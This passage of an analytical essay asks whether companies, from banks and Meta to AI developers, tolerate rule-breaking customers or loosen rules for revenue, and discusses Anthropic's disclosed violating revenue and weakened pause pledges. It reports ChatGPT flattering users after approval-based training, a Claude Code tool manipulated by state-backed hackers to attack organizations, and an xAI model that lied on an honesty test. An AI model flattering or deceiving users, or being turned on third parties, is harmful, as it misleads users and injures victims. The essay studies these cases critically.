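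Other researchers have since failed to find the effect in larger samples. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) tested 768 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East, with smaller prizes of about $14 a toss. Bankers reminded of work reported 5.45 wins in ten tosses and the others 5.33, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the larger, Asia-Pacific sample, both groups reported slightly more wins than honest reporting would explain, so some of these bankers probably cheated whether or not they had been reminded of work.

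The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that the researchers who repeated the study approached 27 financial institutions and only two agreed to take part, perhaps because only banks with a healthy culture were willing. Both were commercial banks, whereas the original bank also did trading and investment. Cohn and colleagues raised both points as objections in their reply, and added that many participants already knew of the original study. About 30% of the Asia-Pacific bankers said they did, but Rahwan and colleagues found no significant effect among the rest either.

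*Bad bankers no more* (Huber and Huber, 2020) used a different task, in which 415 finance professionals could earn more by reporting a false number. The professionals were more honest when the instructions described a financial situation rather than an abstract one, roughly the opposite of what the 2014 result would suggest.

The original numbers can also be read in more than one way. The blogger Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, points out that employees from other industries reported 59.8% wins without any reminder of their jobs, more than the bankers who were reminded of theirs. One could conclude from the same data that bankers are unusually honest outside work. Collins believes neither this nor the original conclusion that thinking about their jobs makes bankers dishonest, and thinks the differences are noise from small samples. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest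 or professional behavior*, argues that the results might reflect professional behavior rather than dishonesty.

The claim that thinking about banking makes people lie therefore has weak support. Collins reasonably adds that answering a few survey questions is very different from working for months alongside colleagues who cut corners, so the failed replications don't rule out a dishonest culture at any particular bank. But staff need not be unusually dishonest to act as Meta's and TD Bank's did. Budgets, pay and who makes the final decision can explain much of that conduct, and an investigator can check these more easily than anyone's character.

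### The case for honest error

A skeptic could still doubt that revenue explains much of a particular company's leniency, because violations are hard to detect. Meta hired a London consultancy, Propellerfish, to find out why its business in China produced so many banned ads. Reuters reports that the consultants found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread, that Chinese firms sold tools for making fraudulent ads look harmless, and that advertisers could use AI to forge identity documents. Closing accounts may only move the problem to other accounts. When Meta's staff proposed shutting some of the worst Chinese accounts in 2025, they expected the advertisers to switch and wrote, "It's likely the revenue will return." Meta's reply, quoted in Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, was that the job of chasing scammers "never ends".

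Wrongful bans do damage too. A small shop that finds nearly all its customers through Facebook could lose most of its income overnight, and its owner might have little idea why. Because honest customers usually far outnumber violators, even a small error rate hurts many of them. In the imaginary marketplace, the stricter threshold blocked more honest sellers than counterfeiters.

Some violating revenue is also unavoidable. A scammer pays for at least a few ads before anyone has evidence against them, and a company that refused every doubtful customer would have few customers left. Judging companies by the size of their violating revenue would punish those that measure it. Outsiders know about Meta's 10.1% because Meta made an estimate, and a competitor that never made one would have no figure to leak.

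These are good reasons not to infer a motive from a total, but they are less convincing when similar companies facing similar fraudsters do better. Propellerfish reported that TikTok was "stricter" than Meta with Chinese advertisers and that Google required thorough identity checks. It also warned that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" were encouraging corruption in that market. The comparison isn't perfect, since scammers will favor the platform with the best audience for them, but the difficulty of stopping fraud can't explain why Meta asked for less identification than Google.

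### Four tests

The company's decisions, especially those it makes after learning about a problem, are better evidence than its totals. Four questions help distinguish leniency for the sake of revenue from honest error.

One test is whether big spenders get more chances. Size alone doesn't justify a higher threshold for banning a customer. A company loses more by wrongly banning a large customer, but a large scammer also reaches more victims. If F (the loss from a wrongful ban) and M (the loss from a missed violator, including victims' losses) both rise tenfold, F / (F + M) stays the same. Meta's strike limits fail this test, unless big spenders got higher limits mainly because they ran more ads. The banks' results are mixed. Danske gave its most profitable customers in Estonia very little scrutiny, but TD Bank let launderers through even on accounts that earned it few fees. The test hardly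 applies to Volkswagen, which broke the rules itself rather than favoring customers who did.

One sign of drift is that a company withdraws measures that work. It may have a good reason, such as too many wrongful bans, but then it should be able to say how many honest customers the measure hurt. Meta stopped approving new Chinese advertising agencies in 2023 because of the "high harm" they caused, then lifted the freeze the next year to "unlock" revenue. It restored the freeze in late 2024 because of the new agencies' misconduct, according to its spokesman, which counts in its favor. TD Bank also shows this sign, though it removed monitoring scenarios more to save the cost of reviewing alerts than to raise income. Volkswagen's software turned down working emissions controls whenever the car was not being tested.

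Sales staff should not be able to veto enforcement. They may have useful information, for instance about why a jeweler deposits so much cash, but they lose income when the company bans a customer and seldom suffer when it misses a criminal. At Meta, the enforcement team wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth did not object before it closed accounts full of banned ads. At HSBC Mexico, business executives overruled the committee that wanted to close suspicious accounts. The facts TD Bank admitted include no such veto. Volkswagen's engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, who was responsible for delivering the engine that depended on the cheating.

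The most telling question is whether known violators stay. Once the company is sure of a violation, p is close to 1 and the expected cost of a wrongful ban, (1 − p)F, almost disappears, so concern for honest customers can no longer explain the delay. Meta kept selling ads to Beijing Tengze after finding that more than half of the ads broke its rules on deception. Danske kept moving non-residents' money after its own auditors had confirmed that some of the customers were shell companies. Volkswagen's managers kept selling the cars after engineers had explained the software to them.

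Even this case could have an innocent explanation. Police warned TD Bank about the network posing as a jewelry business in April 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, yet the network kept accounts there until March 2023. Police sometimes ask a bank to leave an account open so they can watch it. Nearly $120 million of the network's $123 million had also already gone through. An investigator would need to know what the police asked the bank to do before drawing a conclusion from the dates.

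A company can also pass this test by not looking for violations. FinCEN found that between 2018 and 2023 TD Bank processed more than $300 million for a Ponzi scheme that posed as a real estate company. The bank began to report the payments only after an inquiry from law enforcement in 2021, and it left about 98% of them unreported until 2024. Nearly half of the 3,000 or so transactions were checks, most of which the bank's software did not screen. An investigator therefore has to ask first what share of its customers and transactions a company examined, and then what it did about the violators it knew of.

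## How much do AI developers earn from uses they prohibit?

Anthropic estimated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that customers who broke its rules had supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company filed the statement on October 26 because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and has to warn investors about risks to its income. It listed its own enforcement as one of those risks, since tighter restrictions could slow its growth.

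On November 2, Anthropic repeated the estimate in an amended filing and reported revenue of $33.242 billion for the nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The violators therefore paid Anthropic between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The accounts for those months are unaudited, as Rijo notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), but any accounting error is probably small compared with the uncertainty about who counts as a violator.

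### What the estimate counts

Anthropic's estimate includes all revenue from violating customers' accounts up to the moment it limited or ended their access, not just revenue from the prohibited uses. Suppose a software company spends $1 million on Claude, and one employee uses $500 worth of it to write malware. If Anthropic then closes the company's account, the whole $1 million counts, although only 0.05% of it came from a prohibited use. The method is accurate for accounts used only for violations, such as a $200 subscription that a fraud ring bought just to write scam messages.

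The violators include customers who broke Anthropic's commercial terms, and not every such breach is dangerous. One of Anthropic's agreements for schools requires them to follow its policy on supported countries as well as its usage policy, so a teacher who marked essays with Claude while visiting an unsupported country would be breaking the terms.

Some violations of Anthropic's rules mainly threaten the company itself. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors that outsiders had tried to copy its models, sometimes by sending them systematic queries. A customer who does this may pay for many queries, but Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to cut them off, because the copy could become a cheaper competitor. It also has a safety reason, because the copy might lack the original's safety controls. Anthropic gains much less by cutting off a spammer, whose victims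 are other people. A developer could considerably reduce its revenue from prohibited uses by removing the copiers and leaving the spammers alone.

The revenue from a prohibited use is a poor guide to its danger. In September 2025 Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that hackers backed by the Chinese state had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations around the world, including banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Zhou cautions that this is the company's own account. If it is accurate, the attack was one of the most serious known misuses of Claude, yet the hackers' fees would be a tiny share of $33 billion in revenue.

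The estimate could overstate or understate income from prohibited uses. It includes revenue from violators' legitimate work, and presumably from some honest customers whom Anthropic wrongly suspected, but leaves out revenue from violators Anthropic never caught. Anthropic told investors that the number might change as its monitoring improved.

Anthropic's rapid growth makes the estimate more likely to be too low. The company earned just over half of the nine months' revenue between July and September, so it had the least time to investigate the months in which it earned the most. Suppose a developer earns $100 million in one quarter, $200 million in the next and $400 million in the third, and 8% of each quarter's revenue comes from violators. If the developer identifies each violator three months after the payment, by the end of the third quarter it will know about only $24 million of the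 $56 million that violators paid. Unless it corrects for the delay, it will report a share of 3.4%.

### Why the figure is not comparable with Meta's

Meta's 10.1% figure was a forecast of income from the banned ads themselves. For an advertiser like Beijing Tengze, Meta's method would count only the money spent on ads that broke Meta's rules. Anthropic's method would count everything Tengze spent, but only if Meta restricted Tengze's account.

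Because of that condition, Anthropic's method would not have counted spending by advertisers that Meta considered 90% likely to be frauds, since Meta did not ban them. A company that never restricted anyone would report violating revenue of zero. Ranking developers by this measure would therefore favor the most lenient, and a fall in Anthropic's own figure would not by itself show improvement.

Meta and Anthropic also differed in what they knew when they took the money. Meta kept selling ads to businesses it already suspected, and to some it had repeatedly caught. Anthropic's estimate covers customers it identified as violators, in many cases presumably after they had paid. But Anthropic cautioned that identifying a breach and responding to it can each take time, EconoTimes reports, so it may have received some of the money after it knew about the violation.

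A hypothetical customer spends $10,000 a day from January 1. Software flags the account on March 1, a reviewer confirms the violation on March 10, and the developer ends access on April 1. The estimate would combine all $900,000 into a single percentage, although the developer earned $590,000 before it suspected anything, $90,000 while it was checking and $220,000 after it confirmed the violation. Only the last amount resembles the revenue Meta kept when it left accounts open because closing them would cost too much.

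### Is detection working, or is enforcement late?

There is a good case that the disclosure reflects well on Anthropic. The company had to trace violations to particular customers and add up what they had paid, which a business that preferred not to know would have avoided. It published the result while trying to attract investors, who would have been more reassured by a lower number. It also said it had expanded its systems in August and September for detecting violations and restricting customers, and that it expected the violators' share to shrink. The 5% to 7% figure may be high partly because Anthropic had started looking harder for violations.

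The same facts can also support a less flattering account. Anthropic took roughly $2 billion from violators before it stopped them. It expanded enforcement only in the last two of the nine months, shortly before the filing. By then, its quarterly revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Companies also disclose risks to protect themselves from lawsuits if growth disappoints, so Anthropic had a reason besides candor to publish the number.

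Anthropic says it records revenue as it provides the service, which may be before it detects a violation. This explains why the figure is above zero, but we would need to know how quickly the company acted to explain why violators supplied 5% of revenue rather than 1%.

The most useful additional data would therefore be how long Anthropic took to confirm a suspected violation and then to restrict the customer, along with what customers paid in each interval. Anthropic could publish these as totals without naming customers or revealing how its software works. If it usually acted within a day of confirming a violation, the accusation that it tolerated violators for their money would look weak. If its biggest customers kept their access for two months while small ones lost it within a day, there would be good reason to suspect that revenue influenced enforcement.

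How the money was distributed matters for the same reason. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. Revenue of $2 billion from prohibited uses could have come from 200 customers who paid $10 million each, or from ten million who paid $200 each.

The number of bans offers only a rough clue. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. If violators supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in those months too, that is $71 to $100 per banned account. But many of the accounts may have been free, and the revenue estimate also includes customers whose access Anthropic limited without banning them. Most of the money could have come from a few businesses.

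Anthropic could also test its own detection with a random sample. Suppose reviewers examined 2,000 accounts, chosen so that each dollar of revenue had an equal chance of selection, and found 120 violators, 90 of whom the ordinary system had already caught. Violators would then account for about 6% of revenue, and the system would be missing a quarter of that. If a second sample a year later again contained 120 violators but the system had caught only 40, the share Anthropic reported would have fallen from 4.5% to 2% even though violations had not decreased.

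### Customers the developer cannot see

Developers know most about customers who buy from them directly. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models, as Rijo describes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). When a business buys access to a model through one of these companies, the reseller, rather than the developer, may know who the business is and keep the records of what it did, so the developer may earn revenue from the business with little evidence of how it used the model.

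The percentage of revenue a developer reports from prohibited uses can be misleadingly low if it can identify violators only among its direct customers. Suppose such a developer earns 60% of its revenue from direct sales and 40% through cloud companies. If violators supply 10% of direct revenue, the developer will report 6% of its total. That figure would be accurate for the violators it identified, but it would implicitly count revenue from violators who buy through cloud companies as zero. Reporting separate percentages for direct and resold access would prevent the confusion.

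Anthropic could find it awkward to press the cloud companies for more information. It owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, so it depends on them for capacity as well as sales. But they also have reputations to protect, and may do some of the enforcement themselves.

Unauthorized resale is harder to measure. A reseller might open 1,000 accounts under false names and sell access to 5,000 people in a country the developer does not serve. The developer would mistake the accounts for 1,000 separate customers. If it discovered the scheme, it would count all the money as violating revenue, even if nearly everyone was doing ordinary office work. Otherwise it would count none, and it might miss a dangerous user because each account mixes several people's requests.

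Banned customers can also return. Anthropic warned investors that users might get around its safeguards or open replacement accounts, and that the related revenue could then continue or reappear. Until a developer links the old account to the new one, it will appear to have lost a violator and gained a legitimate customer. Its reported share of revenue from prohibited uses will fall, even though the same person is still paying for the same prohibited use.

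Some rules depend on facts that usage records do not contain. US export controls can require the government's permission before people of certain nationalities use a technology, even inside the United States. A developer cannot establish a user's nationality from a name and a payment card, or who controls a company from its country of registration. According to Zhou, Anthropic told investors that its export compliance measures had not always been effective, that outsiders had circumvented its controls, and that it had voluntarily disclosed cases of noncompliance.

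Developers also need records to identify violators later. Some businesses negotiate agreements that stop a developer from keeping their prompts and the model's answers, often because these contain medical details or trade secrets. Software can still check each request as it arrives. But if investigators learn in September how a fraud ring words its requests, they cannot search such a customer's prompts from March. An estimate based on later discoveries will tend to miss violators among these customers, even if the developer prepares it honestly.

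Keeping more data would help with enforcement but could drive away customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's model Fable among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. A developer may therefore feel commercial pressure over what data it keeps as well as whom it bans.

### Comparing developers

Anthropic described the gap between providing a service and enforcing the rules as common across the industry. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta would face the same gap wherever they serve a customer before finding out what the customer is doing. The size of the gap at each company depends on how quickly it enforces the rules and how many customers break them.

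Counts of banned accounts can't be used to work out how much developers earn from prohibited uses. A developer with a popular free product could ban millions of people and lose no revenue, while one that sells mainly to businesses could lose a large part of its income by closing a hundred accounts. Threat reports, in which developers describe the hackers or propagandists they have caught, are better evidence about methods and harm. But developers choose which cases to include, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often similar customers are not caught.

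Even revenue shares calculated in the same way would need some adjustment, because companies prohibit different uses. OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic on gambling, so revenue from the same betting company could count as violating at OpenAI but legitimate at Anthropic. A developer can also make its violating revenue look smaller by prohibiting less. For a fair comparison, each company would have to report revenue from a shared list of uses, such as fraud and malware, over the same period, and separate what it earned before and after confirming each violation.

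### What stricter enforcement would cost

Anthropic did not tell investors how much revenue it expected to lose through stricter enforcement, or when. It could lose less than 5% to 7%, because some customers might stop the prohibited use and keep paying for permitted uses, and others might come back under new names.

A company growing as fast as Anthropic could bear even the full loss. Its revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. If revenue were on course to grow that much again, but Anthropic removed customers who supplied 6% of it and none returned, revenue would still grow by 38%. If the underlying growth were only 5%, the same decision would make revenue shrink by about 1%. Enforcement that seems cheap during a boom could look very expensive a few years later, when Anthropic would also have to explain its results to the buyers of the 825 million shares in the offering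 described in its *S-1/A-3*.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, from 144% in the second, but enforcement can explain little of the slowdown. Losing 7% of revenue throughout August and September would have cost the company about $800 million, and adding that back would raise third-quarter growth only to about 54%. Anthropic said that new model pricing and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz mainly blames the slowdown on the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors'.

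The cost of enforcement also depends on whether the developer has spare computing capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than long-term ones. If a violator pays $100 for work that takes $110 of short-term capacity, the developer saves $10 by banning the violator. It also loses nothing from a ban if it can give the capacity to an honest customer who is waiting for it, much as Meta can sell a scammer's advertising space to the next bidder.

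If demand fell, the temptation to tolerate violators would be much stronger than it was in 2026, when Anthropic was short of capacity. Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A developer with idle computers that it has already paid for saves almost nothing by turning a customer away, and loses nearly the whole $100.

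AI developers also have commercial reasons to be strict. Anthropic warned that if it failed, or seemed to fail, to keep foreign state actors from misusing its technology, it could face regulatory action and lose business. It told investors more generally that the US government's actions and attitudes toward it could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In the threshold formula, these risks raise M, the cost of missing a violator. They raise it much more for a state-backed hacker than for a spammer, whom no government is likely to notice.

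Lost revenue is better evidence of a developer's willingness to enforce its own rules when the developer gives it up voluntarily. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Anthropic suspended access for every customer and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions. The suspension must have interrupted sales, but it is weak evidence about how Anthropic enforces its own rules because the company was obeying the government.

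Choosing to cut off a whole class of customers, as Anthropic did with companies controlled from China, is a better test. The cost is hard to state precisely because the sales never took place. Suppose a developer cuts off customers who pay $20 million a month. If their spending would have stayed level, the developer gives up $240 million over the next year. But Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a typical group of customers paid about nine times as much as it had a year earlier. If the excluded customers' spending had grown steadily at that rate, the loss over that year would be about $870 million.

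Both numbers would be too high if many of the customers kept buying through foreign subsidiaries or resellers. An outside auditor could check old invoices to confirm what the customers had been paying, and then look for the same users behind new accounts, because the invoices alone would show that the developer had closed the accounts but not that it had given up the revenue.

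## Have AI developers loosened their rules for commercial reasons?

A developer that doesn't want to turn customers away can loosen a rule instead of ignoring it. Since 2024 the largest AI developers have loosened rules on how their chatbots treat people, what customers may do with their models, and when the companies must halt their own work. They have rarely given money as the reason. In a few cases an internal document or the company's own account shows the deciding reason. In the others, outsiders have to infer a motive from who benefited and which rules the company tightened at the same time.

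### Chatbots that people come back to

Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules were in a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and admitted that enforcement had been uneven. The Pulitzer Prizes honored Horwitz and Tham of Reuters for detailing Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation".

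Stone's explanation is hard to accept in full, because that many reviewers would normally catch one writer's careless slip. The evidence of a commercial motive is weaker. Current and former employees told Reuters that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on increasing chatbot use. Two of them said that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. These accounts describe the pressure on the people who wrote the rules, but nobody has produced a document linking the passage about children to usage or income.

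*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May 2025, explains in more detail how users' approval outweighed a warning. On April 25, OpenAI had released an update that made ChatGPT praise bad ideas and encourage users' anger and impulsive plans, even though the company's published guidelines for its models already prohibited flattery. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

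OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose a user shares a business plan in which the costs exceed the sales. One answer points this out, and another calls the plan inspired. If more users approve of the second, training will make such answers more common. OpenAI concluded that the new score had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

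Before the launch, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later said this was "the wrong call". In November 2025 the New York Times reported that users had also been more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose.

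A company that wants people to return every day has a commercial reason to prefer a model that flatters them. But approval is also a sensible measure of quality, since people usually like a better product more, and OpenAI could have made this mistake without thinking about income. It reversed the decision within days and said it would let concerns about a model's behavior block future launches even without a measurement to support them. The episode is best read as an honest error that the company's choice of measurements made likely. Holmström and Milgrom's economic model predicts such errors, because OpenAI could measure approval but not yet flattery.

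xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made payment part of its response to misuse of its chatbot, Grok. The company's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people. Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. On January 9, 2026, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, although they remained free in the separate Grok app. A spokesman for the British prime minister said this turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". On January 14, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

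For five days, the main restriction on image tools on X was the price. X argued that charging for them makes abusers easier to hold to account, and a payment card is easier to trace than a free account, but a subscription does not make a forbidden use acceptable. The Washington Post reported in February that xAI had relaxed its limits on sexual material while trying to increase the time people spent with Grok. If so, xAI made the commercial decision before the scandal, and the paywall was a poor first attempt to contain it.

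### Military customers

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses by name. The company then replaced this with a narrower ban on using its services to develop or use weapons, so militaries could now use them for tasks such as paperwork or computer security. In its changelog, OpenAI said only that the policy was now "clearer" and offered "more service-specific guidance", without mentioning that it had removed the military ban. After journalists at the Intercept noticed the change, OpenAI said it was already working with the Pentagon's research agency on cybersecurity tools and wanted its policy to allow such projects.

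In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

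Other developers moved in the same direction. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military applications and reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

The new rules opened a market that was small at first. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's parent company had taken in about $350 billion the year before, so even the full sum would have added less than 0.1%. Executives may have expected much larger contracts to follow, or wanted to please an administration that could hurt them in other ways. They may also have believed their stated reasons. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*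 (2026) argues that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and defend critical infrastructure, and many people with no financial stake agree. Since this argument and the commercial motive both favor the new rules, the decision to adopt them is weak evidence of which one mattered.

### The revisions of November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both put new usage policies into effect in November 2026, and each company tightened its rules more than it loosened them. Rijo compared the old and new wording of Anthropic's policy, and *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) sorts the changes by the kinds of business they affect. OpenAI's earlier rules are in its October 2025 policy.

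| Company | Subject | Earlier rule | Rule from November 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Political campaigns | No personalized targeting of voters | No general ban on targeting; deceiving or intimidating voters is still banned | Looser |
| Anthropic | Automated content for publication | A person must review it, and readers must learn that AI was used | No longer on the list of high-risk uses | Looser |
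| Anthropic | Machines that can injure people | No specific rule | A qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time | Stricter |
| OpenAI | Government work | OpenAI must approve national security and intelligence uses | OpenAI must also approve law enforcement uses | Stricter |
| OpenAI | Sensitive areas such as credit and housing | No automated "decisions" without human review | No automated "actions" without it, including transactions and submissions | Stricter |
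| OpenAI | Services that pass on access to its models | No approval rule | OpenAI must review and approve the service | Stricter |

Anthropic also spelled out that its weapons ban covers targeting and fire-control software, and that its surveillance ban covers analysis of old data as well as live tracking. Anthropic says most of the updates clarify existing rules, which is a fair description of these two changes but not of the removal of a ban.

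Anthropic has now loosened its campaign rule twice. Until September 2025, it banned all campaign and lobbying content, as Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* explains. It then banned only deceptive, disruptive or voter-targeting uses, and fourteen months later it dropped the general ban on targeting. Each change was public and fairly small, but together they replaced a ban on campaign material with a ban on dishonest campaign material.

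The revised rule has a reasonable defense. A candidate for a town council might want to write to renters about rents and to homeowners about property taxes, as campaigns did long before AI. The objection is that software can now write a different message for every voter, aimed at whatever that person fears. A rule against deception is weak protection, because each message can be true while the campaign tells different people incompatible things.

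Revenue probably had little to do with the change. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of conversations in its American consumer app over one week were about elections or voting. Campaigns would more often buy Claude through software firms, which this figure excludes. But if such firms spent $50 million a year on Claude, an invented and probably generous amount, they would add little more than 0.1% to the revenue Anthropic was earning in 2026. The rule also took effect nine days after the midterm elections, and a company hoping to profit from them would probably have changed it before they took place.

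The change for published content has more commercial value. Publishers and marketing firms produce text in bulk, and paying someone to check every item can cost more than generating it. Anthropic says it revises the policy each year partly in response to customer feedback. Customers know best where a rule is clumsy, but they also have an interest in weaker rules, and the readers of an unreviewed article are not asked for feedback. This is some evidence of commercial influence, but not of how large it is. The stricter rule for machines is evidence against such influence, since it makes Claude more expensive to use in robotics.

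Commercial interest can also make rules stricter. OpenAI's new policy has detailed rules against customers using its models to help train others, and the stated reason is the risk of copies without safeguards. But the ban covers only models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. It would not cover a capable model that lacked safeguards but did not compete with OpenAI. The wording fits the aim of protecting OpenAI's sales better than it fits the stated reason, although the most capable copies would usually be competitors too.

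The approval rule for intermediaries is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to give up income. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved services must meet OpenAI's protection standards, investigate suspected misuse and enforce the rules consistently. Some resellers will fail the review or decide it isn't worth the trouble. If OpenAI applies the rule, it will also learn more about customers whom developers often cannot see.

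### The pledge to pause

The most important changes concern what developers will do if their own models become dangerous. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability before the matching safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, weakens this to a promise to delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

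This clause therefore doesn't require a developer to delay if it is level with or behind its competitors. If every developer adopted the same wording, the clause would require at most one of them to delay, and none if the race was close, however dangerous the models were.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The strongest version of this argument is that a careful developer could increase the total harm by withdrawing its model. Suppose three developers have 30 million users each. The careful one causes one serious accident per million users and the other two cause three, for a total of 210. If the careful developer withdraws its model and its users move to the others, the total rises to 270. The careful developer also loses its access to the most advanced models, its influence over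 laws that might bind everyone, and the income that pays for its safety research. For the gravest dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the number of users matters less than whether anyone releases the model, and a rival might release such a model a few months later.

However, the pause in this example does harm only if more than a third of the careful developer's users switch. If its competitors were only 25% more accident-prone than it is, more than 80% would have to switch. The argument is therefore strongest for a developer that is much safer than its rivals, and each developer judges for itself whether it is. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. These grades don't measure accident rates, but they give little reason to think that one company is much safer than the others.

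Critics also point out that Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise. A pledge to stop is worth having because it applies when stopping is expensive. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Tegmark blames the companies for the race itself, because they spent years stalling the regulation that would have bound them all. A developer that stopped publicly, at great expense, would also give governments better evidence of danger than any report it could publish while continuing to sell. Nobody can say how governments would respond, so this last point is not a firm rebuttal.

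Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less familiar reason for the change. He said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If the tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have had to slow down at ruinous cost, so everyone involved had a reason to hope for a different result. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable calls. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict policy can bias the tests used to enforce it, and companies might test more honestly under a looser one.

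This argument is serious, and awkward for Anthropic. A senior insider has confirmed that the consequences of obeying a safety rule put pressure on the people who judged whether it applied. Loosening the rule relieves that pressure by removing the consequences, just as a bank could take pressure off its analysts by no longer requiring them to report suspicious payments. Anthropic could instead have kept its promise and given the judgment to someone who had no stake in the outcome.

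### Clauses about competitors elsewhere

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of February 2025 that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

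OpenAI's condition is easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's. A competitor's release is public, and people can argue about whether its safeguards were comparable. Anthropic's condition depends on whether its managers believe it has a significant lead, and that belief depends partly on how good its competitors' unreleased models are.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. They called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios cautions that the institute has long argued for drastic action and that several of the seven reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. This matters more for the reviewers' grades, which depend on judgment, than for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing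 the old and new texts.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a pause. According to the institute, they would pause only if many companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms others could verify. None of the companies committed to stopping first or defined what would trigger a pause.

Developers have also kept a rule but concluded that it did not apply. Gallagher describes three cases in an article that draws on monitoring by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

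- OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards in case the model itself acted against its users' or developers' intentions. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said that these safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
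- Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When an upgrade to its Deep Think system more than doubled the score that Gemini 3 Pro had reached on a reasoning test, Google at first relied on the evaluations of the older model. It later said it had done additional ones, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch.
- In August 2025, xAI set a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding.

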